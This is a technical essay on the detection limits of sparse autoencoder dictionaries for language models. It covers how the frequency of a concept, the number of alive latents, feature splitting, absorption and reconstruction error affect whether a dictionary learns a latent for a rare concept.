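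The overlap is good evidence that the number of alive latents matters more than width. If width had set the scale, the largest dictionary's curve would have been shifted from the smallest's by a factor of almost three after rescaling. But the three dictionaries came from one model, one research group and one set of concepts, so they are not three independent confirmations. The alive counts also span only a factor of 11.

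The 50% point kept pace with the number of alive latents, which is somewhat surprising because larger dictionaries use some of their extra latents on concepts that smaller ones already cover. A single San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary, for example, became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Other extra latents covered new concepts, such as a group about earthquakes in the two larger dictionaries that had no counterpart among the nearby latents of the smallest. The rule summarises the net result of both processes for the names tested. Another training method might split old concepts and add new ones in different proportions.

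### From the 50% point to the 95% point

At the 50% point, a search misses half of the concepts. A laboratory would not call that frequency a detection limit, and Armbruster and Pry rejected limits calculated from blanks alone for the same reason. The 95% point is at a higher frequency, and the steeper the curve, the closer the two points are.

Templeton and colleagues describe the curve's shape but give no slope in the text, so the size of the gap has to be illustrated with assumed slopes. A standard formula for a sigmoid in log frequency is the logistic curve:

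$$h(f) = \frac{1}{1 + (f_{50}/f)^{s}}$$

Here $h(f)$ is the hit rate at frequency $f$, and a larger $s$ makes the curve steeper. Setting $h$ to 0.95 gives

$$\frac{f_{95}}{f_{50}} = 19^{1/s}$$

The values of $s$ below are examples and do not come from the study.

| Assumed slope $s$ | Hit rate at 10 times the 50% frequency | 95% point ÷ 50% point | 95% point, smallest dictionary | 95% point, largest dictionary |
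|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 4.4 | 1 in 236,000 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 1 | 91% | 19 | 1 in 54,000 | 1 in 618,000 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 361 | 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 33,000 |

With a slope of 1, the largest dictionary has a 95% chance of covering a concept only if the concept occurs at least once in about 618,000 tokens. The smallest dictionary already has a 50% chance of covering rarer concepts, those that occur once in a million tokens. Raising the chance from 50% to 95% would therefore require a larger increase in concept frequency than the reduction in the 50% point achieved by making the dictionary 32 times wider.

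The swine fever assay needed roughly six times as much DNA for a 95% hit rate as for a 50% one. If the same ratio held for the largest dictionary, it would reach a 95% hit rate for concepts that occur about once in 2 million tokens. But the assay repeated one reaction under controlled conditions, while the dictionary study compared hundreds of different concepts, so the dictionary's hit rate probably rises more gradually with concept frequency.

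Dictionaries still have latents for some concepts far below the 95% point. With a slope of 1, the largest dictionary would have a latent for about 10% of concepts that occur once in 100 million tokens and about 1% of those that occur once in a billion. A latent for a very rare concept is therefore poor evidence about the detection limit, because anyone who browses millions of latents will find some for concepts well below it.

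Measuring the 95% point directly would take more concepts than the study had in any one category. To be 95% confident that the hit rate at some frequency is at least 95%, researchers need 59 concepts of about that frequency and no misses, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. For the category of chemical elements, half of the periodic table would need to have about the same frequency. Suppose a category has 150 concepts spread evenly over five powers of ten, which leaves 30 for each. If 28 of the 30 are hits, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from 78% to 99%. Combining four such categories gives 120 concepts per power of ten, and 114 hits would narrow the interval to between about 89% and 98%. Fitting a curve to all the concepts at once makes better use of the data, but the estimate then depends on the assumed shape of the curve near the top.

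### Miscounted names and misjudged latents

The frequency of a name can differ a good deal from the frequency of the concept. Templeton and colleagues give the example of lead, where a text search also counts the verb, so the metal appears much more common than it is. If the dictionary has no latent for the metal, it then seems to have missed a common concept.

A rare concept can be miscounted as common if its name has a common spelling. A few such errors hardly change the frequency at which the hit rate reaches 50%, but they can greatly change the frequency at which it reaches 95%. Suppose 6% of the apparently common names are rare concepts of this kind, and the dictionary lacks latents for them. The measured hit rate will then level off at 94% and never reach 95%. Checking every miss among the common names by hand would correct most of these errors.

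The search also undercounts, because it requires a space on either side of a name and so misses mentions followed by a comma or full stop. If 30% of mentions come just before punctuation, the true frequency is about 1.4 times the measured one. That could be enough to move a 50% point from slightly below one over the number of alive latents to slightly above it, so the small difference in the original finding is weak evidence about which side the point falls on.

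The hit rule can produce both false misses and false hits. It examines only the five most active latents, although up to about 300 are active on an average token, so a concept whose latent ranks sixth counts as a miss. A latent for only part of the concept counts as a hit. The advantage of examining five latents per concept, whether the dictionary has one million or 34 million, is that chance matches should not increase with width as they do when a search covers every latent. Templeton and colleagues do not describe a blank test, which could use invented names, such as that of a made-up element.

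One-word names are also an easy case, because a latent can pass by responding to the name in the prompt. Most texts about a city or a vegetable use its conventional name. Texts that show deception rarely name it, since people who deceive rarely announce it, and these texts have few words in common. The similar thresholds for elements, cities, animals and foods suggest that the rule extends to other concrete nouns, but they provide little evidence about abstract concepts or a model's behavioural tendencies.

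The shape of the curve also has two possible explanations, because each data point is a different concept in a single training run. At the frequency where half the concepts get a latent, every concept may have a 50% chance of getting one in each training run. Alternatively, half of the concepts may be easy to learn and always get one, while the other half never do. If every concept has a 50% chance, three dictionaries trained from different random starting points would together cover $1 - 0.5^3$, or 87.5%, of concepts at that frequency. If the same half always get a latent, the second and third dictionaries would cover no additional concepts. Retraining at the same width and searching for the same names would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

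### The model's training text and the dictionary's

A rare concept may lack a latent either because the dictionary was trained on too few examples of it or because the model was trained on too few to form a clear direction for it. A miss is a failure of the dictionary only if the model represents the concept.

The Claude study cannot separate these explanations. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text very similar to the model's pretraining data, so a concept that was rare in one dataset was also rare in the other. They say it is unclear which of the two frequencies matters.

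Models need a minimum number of examples. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 factual relations, such as the link between a country and its capital. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from the model's activation for the subject to its activation for the answer. They used the map to edit the subject's activation and checked whether the model's answer changed as intended, for example from trumpet to guitar for Miles Davis. The success rate was strongly correlated with how often subjects and answers occurred together in the training text (r = 0.82). The success rate averaged above 90% once the pairs in a relation had occurred together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B.

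These thresholds are much lower than those found for dictionaries. OLMo-7B was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so 1,000 occurrences amount to one in 2 billion tokens. The largest Claude dictionary has its 50% point at one in 11.7 million, about 170 times more frequent. If Claude 3 Sonnet resembles OLMo, it would have formed linear representations of many facts that are far too rare for the dictionary to capture. The comparison is loose, because Merullo and colleagues measured maps for whole relations instead of directions for single concepts. They also found that the threshold is a number of occurrences, so the equivalent frequency depends on how much text the model was trained on.

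The results for London boroughs support the same conclusion. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of the boroughs, so its training text contained enough examples for it to learn them, but 40% had no latent. This isn't proof, because a model can produce a name without representing it as one direction in the middle layer, where Templeton and colleagues trained the dictionaries. A linear probe for each missing borough would be a better test.

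An experiment that changed only the dictionary's training text gives clearer evidence. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started with an existing dictionary of 16,384 latents for Google's Gemma-2b. They trained one copy further on general web text and another on 13.9 million tokens that a search system had picked from the same web text for their similarity to physics papers. For each latent, they listed the ten tokens whose probability it raises most directly, then calculated the share of tokens in physics papers that appeared on at least one list. The dictionary trained on physics-like text covered a significantly higher share of the rare tokens.

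A concept's frequency in the dictionary's own training text therefore matters even when the model stays fixed. Muhamed and colleagues use a weak test for a hit, because they check which words a latent promotes and not whether it fires when the concept is present. They also did not estimate the frequency at which the hit rate reaches 50%.

Templeton and colleagues suggest that finding a latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion alive latents. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, one commenter objects that a dictionary finds whatever is in the data it gets, and mentions a dictionary trained only on chess. The objection is compatible with the estimate, provided that frequency is measured in the dictionary's training text. Chess moves are rare on the web but make up all of a chess dataset, so a detection limit is incomplete unless the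 body of text is specified.

### The detection limit of the dead-latent test

The rule depends on the number of alive latents, and the sample of 10 million tokens that Templeton and colleagues used to count them can miss a working latent that fires rarely. The count therefore has a detection limit of its own. If a working latent fires independently on a share $r$ of tokens, the chance that it stays silent throughout a sample of $n$ tokens is about

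$$e^{-nr}$$

| Firing rate of a working latent | Chance of counting as alive in 10 million tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million tokens | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 3.3 million tokens | 95% |
| 1 in 11.7 million tokens | 57% |
| 1 in 100 million tokens | 10% |

The test therefore has a 95% chance of recognising a latent as live if it fires once in 3.3 million tokens. This limit hardly matters for the smallest dictionary, but the latents of most interest in the largest one fire too rarely for the test to detect reliably. The largest dictionary has an even chance of covering a concept that occurs once in 11.7 million tokens, and a latent that fires at that rate would count as dead about 43% of the time.

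A sample is more likely to miss a latent that fires in bursts than one that fires equally often but evenly. A latent for a small town may fire ten times in one article about the town and nowhere else. If it fires once in 11.7 million tokens on average but always in bursts of ten, the bursts come once in 117 million tokens on average. A sample of 10 million tokens made up of whole documents would then miss it 92% of the time.

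The 65% of latents reported as dead in the largest dictionary may therefore include some that work. If all of them did, the dictionary would have 33.6 million alive latents instead of 11.7 million, and the rule would put the 50% point at a frequency almost three times lower. The true number is probably much closer to the reported one, because Gao and colleagues found that very large shares of latents die when training includes no countermeasures. Some latents that fire extremely rarely may also be dying and represent nothing useful. The sample would need about 35 million tokens to have a 95% chance of including a firing from a latent that fires once per 11.7 million tokens.

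These errors affect the rule of thumb but not the measured 50% points, because the search for elements and cities did not depend on the count. They matter when someone applies the rule to another dictionary, because researchers define "alive" very differently. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) requires a latent to be active on at least 0.5% of samples. Applied to tokens, that threshold would allow at most 60,000 alive latents in any of the Claude dictionaries. Fewer than 300 latents are active on an average token, and each alive latent would contribute at least 0.005 to that average, so the limit is 300 / 0.005 = 60,000. The rule of thumb would then give a 50% point of one in 60,000 tokens or more frequent, for a dictionary whose reported figure is near one in 11.7 million.

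*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) uses a different cutoff. It studies only latents that have at least 15 activating texts in 2 million tokens and that still activate on 90% of those texts after shortening. Together, these filters exclude 51% of latents in Google's Gemma dictionaries at a width of 65,000 and 79% at one million. The filters suit the paper's purpose, but the number of latents that pass them is not the count of alive latents that the rule requires.

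Counting a latent as alive also doesn't show how often it fires. In one dictionary examined in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), 99.3% of latents fired at least once in a million tokens, but 75% of them fired less than a tenth as often as they would have if all latents had been used equally.

### Firing rates and concept frequencies

The Claude figures show why researchers can't read the detection limit off a plot of how often each latent fires, even though they can produce such a plot without choosing any test concepts.

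On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token. Dividing this by the 11.7 million alive latents gives a mean firing rate of at most about one in 39,000 tokens. The 50% point under the rule is much lower, at one in 11.7 million. Using the mean firing rate as the 50% point would therefore understate the dictionary's sensitivity by a factor of up to about 300.

Part of the difference comes from latents that fire very often and raise the mean. The wording of a text also affects how often latents fire. Templeton and colleagues found that many country latents fire throughout a description of the country as well as on its name, so one mention of Rwanda can produce many firings. Weak activations add further firings because they are less specific. For example, the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge also responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks.

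A latent can fire rarely because its concept is rare or because it covers only a narrow slice of a common one. For example, some of the eleven San Francisco latents in the largest dictionary may fire very rarely, even though San Francisco is a common subject. A rarely firing latent is therefore not proof that the dictionary covers rare concepts, and only a search that starts from the concept can distinguish the two cases.

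### No repeat on another model

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Claude measurement on another language model. The rule therefore rests on one study of a model from early 2024, with dictionaries that other researchers cannot retrain.

More latents may not always bring more coverage. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, the closest recent work, compared four types of dictionary for image models at six widths. On the bird attributes, with the untrained baseline subtracted, matching scores peaked at 512 latents for one type and at 256 for another, then fell as the dictionaries grew. On the collection of everyday objects, scores for the same two types held steady or kept improving. The scores are averages over all attributes, so they do not show whether scores for the rare ones rose or fell, and all of the dictionaries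 were small.

Researchers already have much of what a repeat would need. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the predecessor of the Gemma dictionaries described earlier, includes dictionaries at six widths, from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents, all trained on the same data. If nearly all of those latents are alive, the rule predicts 50% points from one in 16,000 to one in 524,000 tokens. A name at the rare end of that range would occur about 1,900 times in a billion tokens, so frequencies would be easy to count. The release includes latent firing rates, measured over about 20 million tokens, but not concept frequencies.

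He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They used FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, so anyone could count concepts in the dictionaries' training text rather than in a substitute. They evaluated reconstruction and the use of latents to make a model refuse requests, but did not test how coverage varies with concept frequency.

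The most informative version of this experiment would use the OLMo models, because their full training text is public. Merullo and colleagues counted about 10,000 terms across roughly 2 trillion tokens of it in about a day on 900 processors. With those counts, a researcher could choose names that are equally common in the model's training text, vary how often they appear in the dictionary's training text, and see whether the hit rate changes with that frequency.

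## Predicting the limit of a larger dictionary

For Claude 3 Sonnet, the 50% point fell proportionally as the number of alive latents rose, but the largest dictionary had only 11.7 million of them. Predicting the limit of a dictionary ten times that size requires an assumption about how many of the extra latents would represent concepts that had no latent before, and how many would subdivide concepts that smaller dictionaries already covered. A mathematical model shows how much the prediction depends on this assumption, and experiments on GPT-2 and Gemma partly show where the extra latents go.

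### Dividing latents among features

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat the training of a dictionary as a budgeting problem. They adapted the idea from Ari Brill's 2024 model of how neural networks divide their capacity. Feature $i$ occurs on a share $p_i$ of tokens and receives $n_i$ of the dictionary's $N$ latents. On a token where the feature is present, it costs $L_i(n_i)$, which is the remaining reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty. The model assumes that training finds the division of latents that minimises the total cost:

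$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

The loss splits into separate terms like this only if each latent is used for a single feature and different features are at right angles. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real dictionaries violate both conditions.

In the simplest case, every feature is discrete, meaning it is either absent or present at one fixed strength. Each time a discrete feature is present, it adds 1 to the loss if it has no latent and $\lambda$ if it has one. A second latent would not reduce the loss further. A latent for feature $i$ therefore reduces the average loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, so the best dictionary gives one latent to each of the $N$ most frequent features.

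Suppose that frequency falls with rank as a power law, $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. The rarest feature with a latent has rank $N$, so its frequency is

$$p_{\text{rarest}} \propto N^{-(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, which is Zipf's law, the second most common feature occurs half as often as the most common one, the third most common occurs a third as often, and so on. A dictionary with ten times as many latents then reaches features ten times rarer, which matches the Claude results. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the larger dictionary would reach features 32 times rarer.

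This model has a sharp cutoff, whereas the hit rate for Claude rose gradually with frequency. Differences in strength between features could partly explain the gradual rise. Because the reconstruction error is squared, leaving out a feature twice as strong adds about four times as much error, so that feature would get a latent at about a quarter of the frequency.

### Features that can absorb many latents

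Some features need more than one direction. In GPT-2, for example, the representations of the weekday names form a cycle, which takes two dimensions. A *feature manifold* is the set of points, such as a circle or sphere, that a multi-dimensional feature occupies in activation space.

A dictionary can represent a circle with a few latents, but extra latents still lower the loss. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle and found that each latent fired on its own arc. With more latents, the arcs became shorter and the loss kept falling until dozens of latents covered the circle. They call this *tiling*. If extra latents on a common manifold keep lowering the loss, training may allocate latents there instead of to rare features.

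To model this, they let the cost of every feature fall as $L_i(n) = n^{-\beta}$, where a small $\beta$ means that the cost falls slowly and keeps falling. In the best division, one more latent must save the same amount wherever it goes, because otherwise moving a latent would lower the total. The saving on feature $i$ is $p_i\,\beta\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$, and setting it equal for all features gives

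$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

The dictionary finds features down to the rank at which $n_i$ drops to about one latent. The result depends on which exponent is larger.

If $\alpha$ is below $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is below 1 and the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. The frequency of the rarest feature found falls as $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$, as it does with discrete features.

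If $\beta$ is below $\alpha$, then $\gamma$ is above 1 and the most common features take a fixed share of the latents, however many there are. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the ten most common features would take about 71%. The latents on the most common feature then grow in proportion to $N$, so the cutoff lies at the rank where $i^{\gamma}$ is proportional to $N$. The number of features found is therefore

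$$D(N) \propto N^{1/\gamma} = N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

Michaud and colleagues call this regime pathological. The share of latents that find a new feature, $D(N)/N$, tends towards zero as the dictionary grows.

The paper gives the number of features found, and the rarest frequency follows by putting that rank into the power law for frequency:

$$p_{\text{rarest}} \propto D(N)^{-(1+\alpha)} \propto N^{-(1+\beta)}$$

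The exponent $\alpha$ cancels out. When $\alpha$ is large, the number of features found grows more slowly, but each additional feature is much rarer than the last, and the two effects offset each other exactly.

The paper's simulation provides a check on these formulas. Its most common feature is a manifold, all others are discrete, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. With $\beta$ well below $\alpha$, 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Equating the saving from one more latent on the manifold with that from one more discrete feature gives 2.9 million features for $\beta = 0.05$, close to the simulated 3 million. The same calculation for 10 million latents gives 0.56 million. Ten times as many latents therefore find 5.1 times as many features, and the rarest feature found is 11.6 times rarer, close to the factors of 5.0 and 11.2 that the formulas predict.

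The harm in this example is large. If all features were discrete, 100 million latents would find 100 million features. The rarest of those would be about 190 times rarer than the rarest feature found in the simulation.

### Why a limit near 1/N fits both regimes

In both regimes, the detection limit falls as $N^{-(1+m)}$, where $m$ is the smaller of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If a dictionary's limit falls in proportion to $1/N$, then $m$ is small, but this could be because frequencies follow Zipf's law or because common manifolds are taking up most of the latents.

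| Case | Features found with 10 times the latents | Rarest frequency |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ = 0.05, discrete features | 10 times as many | 11 times lower |
| $\alpha$ = 0.5, $\beta$ = 0.05 | 5 times as many | 11 times lower |
| $\alpha$ = 0.5, discrete features | 10 times as many | 32 times lower |

The absolute level of the limit doesn't reliably separate the first two cases either. Suppose the most common feature occurs on every token. Under Zipf's law with discrete features, a dictionary with 10 million latents would reach features that occur once in 10 million tokens. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, it would reach features that occur about once in 7 million. No measurement so far is precise enough to distinguish these two limits.

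The Claude results do count against the third case. The number of alive latents grew about 11-fold from the smallest dictionary to the largest, so an exponent of 1.5 would have lowered the 50% point about 37-fold. Rescaling by the number of alive latents would then have left the two dictionaries' curves a factor of 3.3 apart, but Templeton and colleagues found that they roughly overlapped.

### Estimates of the two exponents

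Researchers can't measure $\alpha$ directly without a list of the model's features. Michaud and colleagues instead sorted the latents of two Gemma dictionaries by firing rate and measured how fast the rate fell with rank. On logarithmic axes, the slopes were −0.74 for 16,000 latents and −0.57 for 32,000. From these, they estimated an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope equals $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative, between −0.43 and −0.26. A value near or below zero would favour the benign regime, in which the number of features found keeps up with the number of latents.

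Firing rates for smaller models are closer to Zipf's law. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a curve to the firing rates of open-source dictionaries and found an exponent of about 1.0 for models the size of GPT-2, so $\alpha$ would be about zero. The fit was excellent for latents ranked between 100 and 20,000, but rarer latents, which matter most to a detection limit, fired less often than the curve predicted. Ayonrinde suggests that many of these rarer latents receive too few training updates and are dying.

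Neither estimate is conclusive, because tiling changes the latents' firing rates. If thousands of latents divide up the manifold of a single common feature, each fires on only a small part of it, and a plot of firing rates would show thousands of moderately rare latents instead of one common feature. A gentle slope could therefore come from gradually falling feature frequencies or from tiling.

The value of $\beta$ depends on the shape of the manifold. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from hollow spheres of various dimensions. On the higher-dimensional spheres, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents, and $\beta$ was about 0.05 for dimensions 6 to 8. Tiling would do the most harm under these conditions.

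When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction and one for its opposite. A likely reason is that a latent fires when the activation extends far enough along its direction, so narrow tiles stop working because the latent can't easily distinguish a strong activation that points somewhat elsewhere from a weak one that points straight along it. The same happened with two types of SAE.

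Michaud and colleagues think this is probably the strongest argument against the pathological regime, because features in real models vary in strength. A manifold that absorbs only 16 latents would have little effect on a dictionary with millions of them.

The arrangement of latents in real dictionaries gives some further evidence. Tiling a low-dimensional manifold should produce many latents with almost identical directions. In Gemma dictionaries, only 10 to 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour, and in the one dictionary that Michaud and colleagues examined more closely, all of those neighbours were dead. Dictionaries for Inception-v1, an image model, had a larger share of near-identical latents, although some may have been duplicates. This test would miss tiling in higher dimensions, because even ten thousand directions spread over a sphere in eight-dimensional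 space have a cosine similarity of only around 0.9 with their nearest neighbours.

Michaud and colleagues say they have not settled whether real dictionaries are in the pathological regime, because they know neither the true feature frequencies nor the shapes of real manifolds.

### Moving latents from one dictionary to another

Researchers can look at what the extra latents in a larger dictionary represent instead of estimating exponents. The larger dictionaries trained on Claude contained both refinements of the San Francisco latent and new latents about earthquakes. The number of San Francisco latents grew elevenfold, almost exactly as much as the number of alive latents. This growth is expected for common features in the pathological regime, but one example that the researchers picked to illustrate splitting is very weak evidence for that regime.

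In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed a systematic test called stitching. They insert one latent from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measure how the reconstruction error changes. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and if it rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

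Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so they also used a shortcut. A latent in the larger dictionary counts as *novel* if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary is below 0.7. Otherwise it is a *reconstruction latent*, a copy or refinement of something in the smaller dictionary.

Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, give the counts for two GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents.

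| Latents in the larger dictionary | Error fell when inserted | Error rose when inserted |
|---|---|---|
| 657 novel | 628 | 29 |
| 879 reconstruction | 281 | 598 |

One novel latent responds to the phrase "make sure". Its closest match in the smaller dictionary, a latent for words such as "suggest" and "report", has a similarity of only 0.35. Both dictionaries reconstruct text with this phrase worse than other text, but the smaller dictionary's error increases twice as much.

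The shortcut is fairly reliable for novel latents, since 96% of them lowered the error. It is less reliable for reconstruction latents, almost a third of which also lowered it. Bussmann and Leask call the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrary, and it had to be lowered to 0.4 for Gemma dictionaries. As a control, Leask and colleagues also compared dictionaries of the same size. Only 6% of latents counted as novel, against 43% in the table, so differences between training runs explain little of the result.

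Bussmann and Leask then went through their GPT-2 dictionaries in order of size and built a combined dictionary, adding only latents that had no close match already in it. Its growth shows how the share of novel latents changed. The last column shows what that share would have been if the number of features found had grown only as $N^{0.7}$, the rate in the pathological regime with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$.

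| Dictionaries added | Latents examined | Share novel (calculated) | Share expected under $N^{0.7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 1,536 | 43% | 43% (starting point) |
| 3,072 to 12,288 | 21,504 | 42% | 26% |
| 24,576 and 49,152 | 73,728 | 40% | 16% |

The share barely fell while width grew 32-fold, as expected in the benign regime. This is the most direct evidence available that larger dictionaries keep finding new things, but the test would count two latents on the same manifold as different if their directions were more than about 45 degrees apart, so latents that tile a high-dimensional manifold could be counted as novel. The dictionaries are also tiny compared with Claude's. Neither study measured how common the concepts behind the novel latents were, and a dictionary could gain thousands of novel latents for moderately common concepts without gaining any for very rare ones.

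### When splitting helps and when it doesn't

A latent that refines an old concept can still count as a hit for a rarer one. Bussmann and Leask found one latent for weekdays in their smallest dictionary and separate latents for individual days in the dictionary with 49,152 latents. A search for "Monday" would therefore miss in the smallest dictionary and hit in the larger one, although the extra latents are redundant for a search for "weekday". Splitting lowers the detection limit for narrow concepts, even though a stitching test would count most of the new latents as refinements.

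Splitting can also use up latents on combinations of concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, one for each colour and each shape, and a blue square activates two of them. With nine latents, one for each combination, a blue square activates only one, so the sparsity penalty favours the larger set even though it adds no information.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second dictionary on the directions of the first. The second dictionary had 2,304 units and used about four of them to rebuild each of the first's 49,152 GPT-2 latents. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by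 guessing. The second dictionary explained 55% of the variance in the directions, so its units did not fully account for many of the latents.

Combinations of features help a searcher when the target is itself a combination, such as a particular person, but they use up latents without helping to find an unrelated rare concept. The allocation model doesn't include combinations, which could take up latents at any width because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of basic features.

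More latents don't reliably help with common, broad concepts either. Leask and colleagues used single latents from the eight GPT-2 dictionaries to predict properties such as the language of a text or whether a product review was positive. Accuracy rose with width on some datasets and fell on others. Broad concepts therefore don't follow the pattern of the one-word names tested on Claude, and a limit measured on such names can't be extended to broad concepts by increasing $N$.

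### Absorption on the first-letter task

A larger dictionary can lose a general concept that a smaller one covered. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B using a concept that anyone can check, the first letter of a word. One latent appeared to detect words beginning with S, with an $F_1$ score of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", which had its own latent.

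The "short" latent supplied the "starts with S" component in place of the general latent. This component was about a fifth as large in its direction as in the general latent's, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's tendency to give S as the first letter of "short". After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

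The sparsity penalty causes this. Representing "short" with both latents requires two to be active, while a single latent that includes the "starts with S" component can represent it alone. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features and four latents. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only together with a more common one, the latent for the common feature stopped firing when both were present.

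Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the width or sparsity did not eliminate it. Its effect on a detection limit depends on the hit rule. A general latent that misses some cases still passes under an explanation rule, because its strongest examples fit the concept, but it may fail an $F_1$ threshold if the threshold is high enough. *Tree SAE* (2026), which uses the same task, counts a latent as representing a letter if its $F_1$ exceeds 0.4, so a latent that misses half of the relevant words can easily pass.

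Splitting matters less on this task because a searcher can find all the parts. One Gemma dictionary has one latent for words beginning with a capital L and another for words beginning with a lower-case l. Chanin and colleagues count a letter as split when an extra latent raises the $F_1$ score by more than 0.03, and Tree SAE uses the same rule.

If absorption affected rare concepts more, the detection limit would be worse than we would predict from the number of latents. The only direct check is in *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a training penalty that discourages similar latents from sharing a concept. To test whether the penalty worked less well for features that appear rarely in a batch of training data, they compared the frequency of each of the 26 letters with its absorption rate in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B.

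Rarer letters showed no sign of being absorbed more. The Pearson correlation between letter frequency and absorption rate was 0.30 (p = 0.135), and the Spearman correlation, which uses only rank order, was 0.40 (p = 0.041). Both are positive, so absorption may be slightly more common for frequent letters. The absorption rates for Q, J and X were all below 10%.

With only 26 letters, the 95% confidence interval for the Pearson correlation runs from about −0.10 to 0.62, which rules out a strong negative correlation. This is reassuring about moderately common features, but even the rarest initial letter is far more common than a concept that occurs once in a million tokens, so the result provides almost no evidence about rare features. It is also unclear whether Jin and colleagues trained this dictionary with their penalty, which would have reduced absorption.

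Absorption rates also vary too much between models to predict one model's rate from another's. With the same type of dictionary, layer number and active budget, Jin and colleagues measured 14.7% for Llama 3 8B and 0.7% for Qwen3 8B. Their penalty reduced the average rate for Gemma from 19% to 7%, so the rate also depends on the training method.

### The part of the activation that dictionaries leave out

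Researchers call the part of an activation that a dictionary fails to reconstruct *dark matter*. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that only part of it consists of rare concepts without a latent, so its total size does not show how much more a larger dictionary could capture.

In tests of Gemma and Llama dictionaries on about 247,000 tokens, multiplying a smaller dictionary's reconstruction error on each token by a constant predicted a larger one's error well, though less accurately as the difference in width grew. Because the errors are this predictable, larger dictionaries fail mostly in the same contexts as smaller ones.

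Engels and colleagues split a dictionary's reconstruction error into a part that a linear map can predict from the original activation and a remainder that it can't. The linear part shrinks as dictionaries grow, which suggests that it includes features that have no latent yet. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stays about the same if the number of active latents is fixed. Engels and colleagues suggest that it comes mainly from imprecise estimates of the features the dictionary does represent. This part makes up much of a wide dictionary's error, so two wide dictionaries will reconstruct the same tokens poorly even if they miss different rare concepts.

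To test this explanation, they trained one new dictionary on the linear part of the error from a Gemma dictionary with 16,000 latents, and another on the nonlinear part. The dictionary trained on the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the other, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points higher for interpretability. These differences support the explanation but are modest. A more powerful encoder reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

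The sample of 247,000 tokens was also too small to show much about individual rare concepts, since a concept that occurs once in a million tokens has a 78% chance of not appearing in it. Reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide to the detection limit in either direction. The error can level off while a dictionary continues to gain latents for rare concepts, because each of those latents has so little effect on the average error.

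### Extrapolating a measured limit

Suppose researchers have measured a 95% point of one in 618,000 tokens for a dictionary with 11.7 million alive latents, and they want to know the limit for a dictionary with 117 million. The one in 618,000 figure is the one calculated earlier for the largest Claude dictionary, using an assumed slope.

| Assumption | Predicted 95% point |
|---|---|
| Ten times the alive latents, exponent 1 | 1 in 6.2 million tokens |
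| Ten times the alive latents, exponent 1.5 | 1 in 19.5 million tokens |
| Ten times the width, with the share of dead latents rising as before | 1 in 3.1 million tokens |

The allocation model supports an exponent of at least 1 when both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive, so the first row is the cautious choice within that model. The third row assumes that alive latents grow about fivefold when width grows tenfold, as they did between the middle and largest Claude dictionaries. Training methods that keep more latents alive would bring the third row closer to the first.

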